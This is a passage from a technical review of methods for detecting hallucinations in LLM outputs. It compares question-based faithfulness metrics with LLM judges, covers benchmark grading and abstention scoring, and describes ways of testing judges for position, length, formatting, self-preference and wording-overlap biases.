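In their main example, a summary describes someone who has collected matchbox labels for the past 15 years. The article supports "matchbox labels" but doesn't mention 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A perfect answering model should label this question unanswerable, because the article doesn't mention anyone collecting anything for 15 years. The metric then marks "matchbox labels" as an error even though it is correct.

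The question repeats the false detail from the summary. A better answering model won't fix this, since "unanswerable" is the correct answer. Longer questions repeat more of these details, so the long questions that helped QAFactEval on SummaC hurt it here. For unfaithful summaries of BBC articles in the CLIFF dataset, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions and 44.8% of QuestEval's contained a detail missing from the article. For CLIFF's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which have far fewer such details, the figures were 11.1% and 9.1%.

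Inherited errors don't explain all of the failures. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval passed 92.8% of true phrases when the question had no inherited error and 65.4% when it had inherited an unsupported detail. On the BBC summaries, the two rates were nearly the same, at 65.4% and 63.8%. On a second set of BBC summaries, QAFactEval passed only 29.3% of true phrases even when the questions had no inherited errors. These rates depend on the pass mark, which Kamoi and colleagues set separately for each dataset, but the failures on questions without inherited errors must have another cause.

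A much cruder method located errors more accurately than either metric on all three datasets, although it would miss the St James's Palace error. It marks as false any noun, number, adjective or pronoun in the summary that doesn't appear in the document.

Shorter questions carry over fewer false details from the summary, but they can be too vague. Suppose a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary, but the article also reports rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The model may reasonably give those counties instead, so "Cambridgeshire" fails the check.

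Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions, to test whether better questions would help. The human-written questions located errors no better than QAFactEval's own at any of the three lengths. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that required knowing in advance which phrases were false.

The metrics also test only names and noun phrases, and about a quarter of the false words in these summaries were outside those phrases. A wrong verb, for example, can affect the score only if it appears in a question about something else.

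### What a whole-summary score can still tell

Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that inherited errors do little harm to the score for a whole summary. A question can inherit an error only if the summary contains one, so the extra failures lower scores that should be low anyway. Inherited errors may even help, since a question that repeats a wrong verb can help the metric detect it. This would explain why long questions can work well on SummaC, where the task is to pass or fail the whole summary, even though they are bad for finding the error.

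When scoring whole summaries, the two metrics beat both the word-matching method and an entailment model on one dataset, roughly equalled them on another and did worse on the third.

A low score also doesn't measure how much of a summary is false. If one invented date appears in five questions, it can cause five true details to be marked wrong, while the same mistake in a separate sentence might cause only one failure. Two summaries with one error each can therefore get very different scores.

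Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment. Asking a question that includes nearly everything in a sentence is almost the same as asking whether the document implies the sentence, but it also requires comparing answers, which can introduce errors. This argument seems right for detecting hallucinations, and it applies equally to LLM judges, which can check a claim against the document without turning it into a question.

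### LLMs as question writers

Recent versions of the design replace the specialised models with an LLM. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts one model to write 4 to 10 questions about a summary, including "how" and "why" questions, and to answer them from the document. An answer pair counts only if the similarity between its two answers exceeds 0.6. *LongSumEval* also uses 6 to 12 questions about the document to measure coverage.

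They compared this metric with QuestEval using Kendall's correlation, which, like Spearman's, measures how well two rankings agree. On the consistency of summaries of scientific papers averaging 27,000 words, the new metric reached 0.485 with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.273 for QuestEval. On summaries of government reports of similar length, the new metric got between 0.030 and 0.273, depending on how it compared answers, and QuestEval got −0.182. None of the government-report correlations was statistically significant.

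The long-document results are less informative than they look. They cover 17 documents per dataset, and the test seems to have ranked the 12 summarisation models rather than the individual summaries, because nearly all the coefficients for scientific papers are multiples of 1/66 and 12 models form 66 pairs. One model wrote every summary in QAGS-XSUM, so the comparison there must be between individual summaries. The new metric scored 0.203 on that dataset and QuestEval scored 0.182. The gap was wider on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries from QAGS, at 0.311 against 0.173.

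Nguyen and colleagues also had three people check the questions. These reviewers judged that 98% could be answered from the document and 92% were about key information, but that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. An LLM writes better individual questions than the older generators did, but a handful of good questions can still miss a hallucination. The consistency questions still come from the summary, so they can contain its errors.

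An LLM can also use the failed questions to revise the summary. For patent summaries with low consistency scores, revision raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.86. But the same metric guided the revisions and measured the improvement, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the summaries became more faithful.

Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, compared a question-based check with a more direct one, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both. In the first, the model wrote yes-or-no questions about a summary and answered them from the article. In the second, it listed the facts in the summary and marked each as true or false according to the article.

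Gilhuly and Shahzad test the scorers without human labels by having each method check a summary against itself, where a perfect scorer would give 1. Across seven summarisation systems, the question method scored 0.83 to 0.87 and the fact method 0.87 to 0.93. One system, TextRank, only copies sentences from the article, so its summaries should be almost perfectly faithful, but the question method rated them 0.80 and the fact method 0.88. They suggest that listing facts is easier because it changes the text less, while questions have to be written so that together they cover everything. The systems' scores on the question method differed by at most 0.043, much less than the method's error, so it couldn't reliably rank them.

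Question-based metrics need models that can write and answer questions, which can be a problem in languages with few datasets. For their Slovene version of QuestEval, Đuranović and Robnik Šikonja trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a translation of SQuAD 2.0. Memory limits kept its input to 350 characters, so they had to split articles into pieces and search for the relevant ones. The model also sometimes missed answers that were in the text. Their versions of QAGS and QuestEval gave their highest scores to different summarisers. They didn't try prompting an LLM as a judge in Slovene, which would have been a natural comparison because they were already using GPT-4.1 mini elsewhere in the project.

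### Direct comparisons with LLM judges

Few papers test question-based metrics and LLM judges on the same summaries. An early one, *FactPICO* (2024), compared scores for plain-language summaries of medical trials with expert ratings of how the summaries described the patients, the treatment, the comparison treatment and the outcomes. GPT-4 had a higher rank correlation with the ratings than QAFactEval on three of the four, with the largest gap on the comparison treatment (0.341 against 0.176). QAFactEval was slightly ahead on the treatment itself. Three smaller LLMs (Llama-2, Alpaca and Mistral) all had correlations below 0.1, well behind both question-based metrics. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) included QuestEval in a wider test and found three other scorers, including a prompted ChatGPT, more robust on hard cases.

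The most detailed comparison is from You and Guo. The table gives the AUROC for telling faithful medical summaries from unfaithful ones.

| Scorer | CELLS | PlainFact | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 0.834 | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| QAFactEval | 0.935 | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| QuestEval | 0.664 | 0.701 | 0.864 |
| PlainQAFact | 0.938 | 0.964 | 0.661 |

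GPT-4o was nearly perfect on CELLS and PlainFact, but these tests were easy and may have favoured it. For these tests, You and Guo had GPT-4o rewrite every sentence of researchers' summaries to make it false. Each altered summary therefore gave a judge many errors to detect, and GPT-4o was judging text it had generated itself.

QuestEval had the highest AUROC on the FareBio summaries, which are more realistic because they came from seven LLMs. But its uncertainty range overlaps heavily with GPT-4o's, and the set has only 33 unfaithful summaries, which You and Guo assembled from sentences that annotators had marked as false. The labels are also incomplete, because annotators didn't look for mistakes in sentences they could trace to the source. None of the three datasets tests the usual problem, a mostly accurate summary with one false detail.

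GPT-4o was also less stable. Its standard deviation over five runs was 6 to 17 points, compared with at most 0.2 for PlainQAFact. (This probably refers to one of the correlations in the paper, since an AUROC averaging 0.99 couldn't vary that much.)

Plain-language summaries often add definitions and background that the original abstract lacks, and a metric that uses only the abstract will penalize these additions even if they are true. Unlike QuestEval and QAFactEval, PlainQAFact looks for such additions and checks them against medical textbooks and a clinical reference as well as the abstract. On summaries made up of these explanations, this raised the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.810. It also moves the standard from faithfulness towards factuality.

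### When to use one

A strong LLM judge now looks like the better default for finding hallucinations, though the evidence comes from a few datasets and from judges that newer models have replaced. A question-based metric makes most sense for scoring many summaries on local hardware, when a strong judge is too expensive or the documents are confidential. QAFactEval's models are small enough for this, and it did better than the Llama 3.1 judge on two of the three medical datasets. A question-based metric is also reasonable for comparing new results with older ones that used the same metric, or as a second scorer, with people reading the summaries on which it and the judge disagree.

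The evidence favours asking about noun phrases, using only questions generated from the summary, keeping both safeguards and processing one sentence at a time. A reviewer can start with the failed questions but should read the whole sentence, because the false detail may be in the question rather than the answer.

QuestEval's AUROC ranged from 0.664 to 0.864 across the three medical datasets, so developers should test a metric on their own labelled summaries before relying on it.

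## Setting up an LLM judge to grade facts

An LLM judge is a model combined with a prompt and whatever evidence the developer puts in that prompt. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the outputs stay the same. It makes sense to build a judge in this order:

1. Use a rule, such as a text comparison, wherever a rule can settle the verdict.
2. Choose what the judge sees besides the output, such as a gold answer, a source document or search results.
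3. Define the verdicts, including one for outputs that don't answer the question.
4. Write the prompt, with examples of hard cases.
5. Fix the model version and settings.
6. Record each verdict with the reason for it.

The developer also has to decide whether the judge grades an answer as a whole or splits it into claims.

### What rules can settle

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, used rules for most of their grading. BibTeX is a reference format with separate fields for the author, title, year and so on. They asked three models with web search for the BibTeX entries of 931 scientific papers and scored nine fields in each entry, 25,137 in total. Before comparing a field with the published record, they standardized both, for example by looking up journal and conference names in a table of 141 variants. They marked a field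 correct if it matched any published version of the paper, and missing if the model had left it out.

These rules settled 94.1% of the fields, or 93.6% if fields that don't apply to an entry are excluded. The judge, a small Gemini model, answered two yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 1,472 fields: whether the value partly matched the record, and whether it clearly came from a different paper. A partial match made the field "partially correct", a value from another paper made it "substituted", and anything else was "fabricated".

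None of these labels is "correct", so the judge only sorted the errors, and its mistakes couldn't affect the main result, that 83.6% of fields were correct. But it also couldn't reverse a rejection when a rule was too strict. The rules rejected many titles over minor formatting differences, and 13.9% of titles ended up as partially correct.

Rules can also be too lenient. The rule for authors compared only the first author's surname, and 90.7% of entries passed. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames to match, 79.6% passed. But about a quarter of the new failures came from how a name was written, such as "Ó Séaghdha" with the prefix in a different place.

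To check the judge, a person relabelled 521 fields and agreed with it on 80.4% of them (kappa 0.67). Much of the disagreement came from cases the prompt didn't cover. For instance, when a model gave a journal article the entry type "misc", the judge marked the type as fabricated and the person marked it as partially correct. They agreed on only 2 of 39 entry types. The prompt had examples of partial matches for authors, titles, venues, years, pages and DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers), but none for entry types. BibTeX has few entry types, so a short table of related ones could have settled these cases without a judge.

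### One question, five answers

Suppose the question is "In which year did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and the gold answer is "1969". The table shows how four methods grade five possible answers. The claim-by-claim judge has an encyclopedia article about the mission.

| Answer | Exact match | Word-level F1 | Judge with the gold answer | Claim-by-claim judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1969" | 1 | 1 | Correct | 1 of 1 supported |
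| "July 20, 1969" | 0 | 0.5 | Correct | 1 of 1 supported |
| "1968" | 0 | 0 | Incorrect | 0 of 1 supported |
| "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0 | Not attempted | No claims |
| "1969, with four astronauts aboard" | 0 | 0.33 | Correct | 1 of 2 supported |

If the gold answer is "1969", exact match correctly accepts "1969" but rejects "July 20, 1969" along with "1968". A developer could therefore accept exact matches automatically and send everything else to a judge. F1, the word-overlap measure from QuestEval, gives "July 20, 1969" only half marks because it is more specific than the gold answer.

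The judge with the gold answer handles the first four answers well. It also passes the last one, because it follows the rules of SimpleQA Verified, under which extra details don't matter unless they contradict the gold answer. Apollo 11 had three astronauts, so the answer contains a hallucination, but the judge can't detect it from the gold answer, "1969". The judge may have learned the size of the crew in training, but if it used that knowledge, the grade would depend on which facts it happened to have learned.

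Splitting the answer into claims catches the error only if the judge has suitable evidence. If it had only the gold answer, it would mark both "four astronauts aboard" and the correct "three astronauts aboard" as unsupported. The judge also needs to see the question, because "1969" isn't a claim without it.

However, the share of supported claims doesn't measure whether the model answered the question correctly. The answer "1968, with three astronauts aboard, on a Saturn V rocket launched from Florida" gets the year wrong, but three of its four claims are true. When models add details to short answers, it is better to check the answer itself against the gold answer and the added details against separate evidence.

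The image questions in FACTS use a similar combination. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet. Its response covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text in a corner of the mural, whereas the annotators' longer list of facts has the name in black text below the mural.

### What the judge sees

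Developers can show the judge a gold answer, a source document, search results or a combination of these. The prompt in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) includes the gold answer and a passage of context. The judge compares the response with the gold answer and, if several answers could be right, also checks the response against the passage. This would help with a request such as "Name an astronaut on Apollo 11", where a judge with only the gold answer "Neil Armstrong" might reject "Buzz Aldrin".

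Showing the judge too little of a source can make an output look less faithful than it is. *OARelatedWork* (2024) is a dataset of the sections in which scientific papers discuss earlier research. When the judge saw only short extracts from the sources, the share of statements it couldn't verify rose from 19% to 45% in human-written sections and from 6.8% to 17.7% in sections by GPT-4o-mini. The paper attributes GPT-4o-mini's increase to facts the model added from memory. But the increase was larger in the human-written sections, probably because their writers had drawn on information from across the documents, so missing evidence could explain some of GPT-4o-mini's increase too. Developers who shorten documents to save money can check the effect by running the judge on a sample of full documents and counting how many verdicts change.

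### Verdicts and abstention

Factuality benchmarks differ in the evidence and verdicts they use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 short questions about business, law, health and other fields. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and requires models to cite sources. FACTS has separate parts for answering from memory (Parametric), with web search (Search), about images (Multimodal) and from a supplied document (Grounding). The table compares the judges for six of these tests.

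| Benchmark | Verdicts | Evidence the judge sees | If the model doesn't answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | Gold answer | Not attempted | GPT-4.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Correct, partially correct, incorrect, not attempted | Gold answer | Not attempted | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| FACTS Parametric | Correct, incorrect, not attempted, unknown | Gold answer | Not attempted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, average of three grades |
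| FACTS Search | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | Gold answer | Not attempted | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| FACTS Multimodal | Covers the essential facts or not; contradiction or none | List of facts, image | Fails, since it covers no facts | – |
| HalluHard (except coding) | For each claim: source exists or not; source supports it or not | Text of web pages and PDFs | Adds no claims to the score | GPT-5-mini |

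Without a "not attempted" verdict, the judge would have to grade "I'm not sure" the same as a wrong answer like "1968". With one, the developer still has to decide how to score unattempted questions, and that choice can change which model ranks higher. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. The main FACTS score is accuracy on all questions, which rewards guessing. SimpleQA Verified ranks models by the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. By that measure, GPT-5 scores 59.7 on FACTS Parametric and o3 scores 57.6.

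AA-Omniscience goes further and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the score is:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

In the results from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The highest actual refusal rate was 58%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

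The index also depends on which answers count as "partially correct." Suppose a model gave the five Apollo answers to five different questions. Under SimpleQA Verified's rules, three are correct, one is incorrect and one is not attempted, for an index of 40. But under the AA-Omniscience prompt, answers with more detail than the gold answer are only partially correct. Both "July 20, 1969" and the answer with four astronauts would then be partially correct, leaving only "1969" as correct and lowering the index to 0.

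In FACTS Parametric, the judge grades a response "unknown" when it can't determine whether the response matches the gold answer. Cheng and colleagues report that adding this grade made the grading more accurate, but they don't give figures.

When a response must pass two verdicts, as in FACTS Multimodal, the judge's errors also combine. Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators. It passed 64.2% of the responses that people said covered most of the essential facts, and 82.3% of those in which people found no contradiction. If these errors are independent, a response that people would pass on both counts has about a 53% chance of passing. The judge also passes some bad responses (17.4% on coverage and 21.7% on contradictions), so real accuracy isn't necessarily higher than the scores. The best model's score, 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is therefore not a reliable estimate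 of the share of its responses that people would accept.

### Writing the prompt

A long list of grading rules can easily become inconsistent, as the AA-Omniscience prompt shows. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct for a gold answer of "100 million" because it is right to the last significant figure. In another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a gold answer of 28 (in millions) because it is too detailed. In a third, "1.75" is correct for a height of 1.73 metres, although the last digit is wrong. A judge could follow any of these examples when grading a new number.

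Haas and colleagues could drop the significant-figure rule from the original SimpleQA prompt because their numerical gold answers come with accepted ranges. Counts up to 50 generally have to match exactly, mid-sized quantities can be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. Under the old rule, the judge rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the gold answer was 2,111,578.

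To find the old prompt's weak points, they had the judge grade each response ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and then read the responses with the least consistent grades. Many of these gave the right answer with extra information, gave an approximately correct number, or left it unclear whether they were answering the question. One response, for example, reported finding no footballer with the name in the question but suggested that he might have played at a lower level.

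The new prompt tells the judge to grade only the part of the response that directly answers the question, and it gives more examples of the ways models avoid answering. A response that lists several possible answers must settle on one, because otherwise a model could raise its score by listing guesses. For example, a model that names Obama's daughters as Malia and Sasha but adds that it would need to check is graded correct, while one that offers "Malia and Sasha" and "Malia and Jackie" as equally likely counts as not attempting the question.

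Developers can use the same method on their own prompts before they have any human labels, but it finds only the cases where the judge is inconsistent. A judge that passed the answer with four astronauts every time would look reliable. Haas and colleagues don't report how often the revised judge agrees with people. Jackson and colleagues chose their judge because it matched manual grading better than three other models, but they don't report the level of agreement either.

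### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers usually contain both true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. A claim-based judge splits the answer into short claims and checks each one. The score is the share of checked claims that are supported or, in HalluHard, the share that are hallucinated.

HalluHard's judge works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the claims that come with a citation.
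2. It searches the web for evidence, for up to five rounds, and stops early if it has enough.
3. It opens the most promising pages and PDFs and keeps up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant text.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and whether the source supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim is a hallucination.

If the judge can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

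Reading the sources matters because models often cite a real source for something it doesn't contain. For example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the benchmark was designed to have questions whose answers don't change over time. SAFE, an earlier claim-based judge, reads only the snippets in search results, so it can miss evidence deeper in a page.

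This standard is closer to faithfulness than to factuality. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, while a false statement with no citation doesn't seem to count. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of its claims with web search, the best result in February 2026, and in about 60% without it. Answers to the coding questions rarely cite anything, so the judge instead reads the whole response and looks for packages and functions that don't exist. A lookup in a package registry could do part of this check.

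To check the HalluHard judge, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from 10 responses, which took around 10 hours because they had to read the papers. The judge agreed with their consensus about whether the source supported the claim on 87.9% of claims, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. SAFE matched the consensus on 81.8%, and an OpenAI model with web search matched it on 84.9% at about three times the cost of the HalluHard judge. With so few claims, the HalluHard judge's lead over the OpenAI model is only about four verdicts. All 10 responses were about research questions, so the check gives little evidence of how well the judge handles law or medicine.

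A claim-based judge is better for estimating average factuality across many responses than for certifying a particular response. These responses had about 12 claims each. If the judge grades about 87.9% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, it grades all 12 correctly in only about 21% of responses.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), compared claim-based and direct grading by corrupting good answers. They took 100 questions from real Google searches, each with a paragraph-length gold answer, and had a language model paraphrase the answers and then add errors in four stages. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776, then the year becomes 1781, then the holiday becomes unofficial, and finally British rule becomes Spanish rule. Two evaluators compared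 the model's corruptions with a human expert's on 20 questions, without knowing which were which, and mostly had no clear preference.

The claim-based metric came from RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents. It splits both the answer and the gold answer into claims and checks each claim against the other text. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the gold answer supports, and recall is the share of the gold answer's claims that the answer supports. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. The correlation between this score and the level of corruption was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. For six open models that graded the answers directly, the correlation ranged from −0.62 to −0.74.

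RAGAS ran on GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't among the direct judges, so some of the gap may come from the model. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are a fairer comparison. Its correlation was −0.74 when it graded directly and −0.83 when it split the text into claims for a separate entailment model to compare.

The test's design also favours claim-based metrics. Each stage falsifies roughly the same share of the facts, so a metric that counts facts should decline steadily. In the example, however, the question is whom the United States won its independence from, and the answer correctly names Britain until the last stage. A direct judge that grades only the answer to the question could reasonably pass every earlier version. The study is therefore good evidence that splitting a long answer into claims helps to measure how much of it is wrong, but weaker evidence that direct judges are bad at deciding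 whether an answer is right.

For short factual answers, one verdict against a gold answer is usually enough, and it costs much less than splitting the answer into statements and grading each one. Splitting is worth the extra model calls when answers run to a paragraph or more, or when the developer needs to know which statement is wrong.

### Model versions, repeated grades and records

Reproducing a judge's scores requires knowing its exact version, because providers update their models. Haas and colleagues give the version they used, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Providers also withdraw old versions, so a developer may have to change the judge. It makes sense to regrade a set of old outputs with the new judge first, because otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the model it is grading.

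Cheng and colleagues average three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each FACTS Parametric answer. They also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, with one grade from each. The panel ranked the models in the same order, so they kept the single judge for simplicity. Judges can favour outputs from their own model family, so the matching rankings are some reassurance that using a Google judge wasn't responsible for the high ranking of Google's models, although the panel also included that judge. Jackson and colleagues run AA-Omniscience only once per model because scores barely changed when they repeated the test ten times.

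Averaging several grades reduces the random variation in a judge's verdicts but doesn't remove errors the judge makes every time. If the judge graded the answer with four astronauts three times, it would probably mark it "correct" each time, because the prompt leads the judge to ignore the extra detail.

The judges for SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience reply with a single letter, which takes few output tokens and is easy for a program to read but doesn't show why an answer failed. HalluHard's judge returns separate fields for whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. It also flags technical failures, so that a page that didn't load isn't mistaken for missing evidence.

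A useful log includes the question, the output, the evidence exactly as the judge saw it, the prompt and model versions, the settings, the verdict and a short reason. The reason should point to something a person can check, such as a sentence in the source or a numbered fact in the gold answer. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict, but a reviewer can look up a quoted sentence and see whether it supports the claim.

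## Systematic errors of LLM judges and how to test for them

Some of a judge's errors are systematic, meaning they push the verdict the same way every time for a reason unrelated to whether the output is correct. Averaging repeated grades doesn't remove these errors. For example, some judges tend to pick whichever of two answers comes first. Developers have to look for these errors, often by changing one thing about an output and grading it again.

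Which errors matter depends on the task. Many judges pick the better of two answers (pairwise preference). Others grade one output at a time against a gold answer or a source document, as most factuality benchmarks require.

| Error | Matters most for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Pairwise preference | Swap the two answers |
| Length | Pairwise preference | Add sentences that contain no new facts |
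| Formatting | Pairwise preference | Add or remove headings and bullet points |
| Preference for related models | Both tasks | Compare the judge's errors on each model's outputs |
| Wording copied from the source | Grading facts | Paraphrase true claims and change one detail in copied ones |
| No gold answer or source | Grading facts | Grade the same outputs with and without it |
| Incomplete gold answer | Grading facts | Have people check a sample of rejected answers |

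A judge that is good at predicting which answer people prefer may be bad at identifying which answer is correct. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

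### Answer order

A judge receives the two answers as one text, so their order can affect its verdict. The effect is probably largest when the answers are hard to tell apart.

Flip rate and position bias both measure how the order of the answers affects a judge's choices. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. For 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times, for 24 it picks whichever answer is shown first, and for 6 it picks whichever is shown second. The winner depends on the order in 30 pairs, so the flip rate is 30%. Over all 200 comparisons, the answer shown first wins 70 + 48 = 118 times, a share of 0.59. Position bias is the distance of that share from 0.5, here 0.09. If the 30 pairs had split 15 and 15, position bias would be 0 but the flip rate would still be 30%, so it makes sense to report both.

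Norman and colleagues found position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. Newer models weren't always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had 0.083, which is higher than the 0.045 for the much older GPT-4o. These tests turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may differ in normal use.

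Flip rates were usually higher on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. The median across 16 judges rose from 9% to 17%, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

Repeating the same comparison won't detect position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias and also the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

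Position bias also depends on the prompt and the test questions, so developers should measure it in their own setup. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues measured 0.125 for the same model.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of judge calls. A judge that grades one output at a time could still be affected by the order in which the prompt lists the possible verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, shuffled the options for this reason.

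### Length and formatting

Longer answers are often better because they cover more, and a judge may learn to treat length as a sign of quality even when the extra text adds nothing. The same could happen with headings and bullet points.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice, and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length matters much less than it did for models from 2023. However, with MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02, positive or negative. Such small values for every judge may mean the measure was insensitive.

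Soumik tested whether judges prefer longer answers by using controlled pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where 0 is no preference, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of them preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when length mattered. Controlled pairs seem like a better test than ordinary pairs, where the answers differ in many ways besides length.

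Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and most of it favoured text with Markdown formatting (such as headings, bullet points and bold text) over plain prose.

Length and formatting should matter less to a judge that checks each claim against evidence than to one that chooses the better answer overall. Developers can test this assumption by taking outputs that people have labelled and making one version that repeats some sentences and another that adds formatting. Neither change affects the facts, so the verdicts should stay the same. Some will change by chance, though, so the judge also needs to grade the original text a second time. If regrading the original changes 2 verdicts in 50 and adding formatting changes 9, the judge is probably responding to the formatting. Changes from "incorrect" to "correct" are the most worrying, because they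 let hallucinations through.

A longer answer can also deserve a lower factuality grade. If it makes more claims, it is more likely to contain a false one, and a judge that fails it for a false claim isn't biased against length.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge may give high scores to its own model's outputs because it is biased or because the outputs are good. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing nine judges' scores with expert ratings of more than 5,000 outputs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs higher scores than the experts' ratings justified. They also favoured outputs from other models in their own families. Both models are old, so it is unclear how far this applies to current judges.

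An LLM judge probably accepts some false claims because it learned the same errors in training as the model it grades. If a model learned the false claim that Apollo 11 had four astronauts, it could write that claim and also accept it as a judge. Related models often have similar training data, so they may share the mistake. A gold answer or source document that covers the claim should reduce this problem because the judge no longer has to rely on what it learned in training.

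To test a judge for self-preference, developers can take only the outputs that people marked as incorrect and count how many the judge passes for each model. If it passes 15 of 50 wrong outputs from a model in its own family and 6 of 50 from a model in another, that suggests self-preference, although a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. Developers can check for this by running a second judge from an unrelated family on the same outputs. If it also passes about 15 of the first model's wrong outputs, those mistakes are probably hard to spot.

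Comparing overall pass rates is a less reliable way to test whether a judge favours one model. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, whichever model wrote them. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the judge's pass rate is 80%. For one that is right 50% of the time, it is 57.5%. The judge appears to favour the weaker model because it overstates only that model's accuracy, even though its error rates are the same for both.

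### Wording copied from the source

A claim can copy almost all of a source's wording and still be false. Suppose an article says, "The company will close its plant in Leeds in March after a fire." A summary that changes "March" to "May" still shares 10 of its 12 pairs of neighbouring words with the article. A faithful paraphrase, "A blaze is forcing the firm to shut its Leeds factory", shares no such pairs with the article.

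Godbole and Jia found that scorers tend to miss unsupported claims that reuse the source's wording and to reject supported claims that are worded differently. They tested five scorers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets of claims, source documents and human labels. Two were prompted LLMs, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three were smaller models trained to check claims. They grouped the claims by the share of word pairs that also appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers, the scorers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. All five also rejected more of the supported claims when overlap was low.

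This could distort a comparison between models, because the judge would overlook errors by a model that mostly copies the source and penalize faithful statements by one that paraphrases it. Splitting a long document into pieces also leads to more faithful statements being marked unsupported. When Godbole and Jia gave Bespoke-7B the source in 500-token pieces, it called claims supported about 6% less often.

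A developer can repeat the test by grouping labelled claims by their overlap with the source and calculating sensitivity and specificity for each group. The groups also differ in ways other than overlap, so edited claims are a useful second check. The judge should accept a paraphrase of a supported claim and reject a sentence copied from the source with one name, date or number changed.

### No gold answer or source

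Without a gold answer or a source, an LLM judge can assess an answer only from its text and from what the model learned in training. If the model didn't learn the right answer, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong one that is fluent and plausible.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a system that answers from retrieved passages was asked the typical cost of adding a storey to a home. It replied that the passages didn't contain enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A cautious answer can look especially trustworthy, but whether the caution is justified depends entirely on the source.

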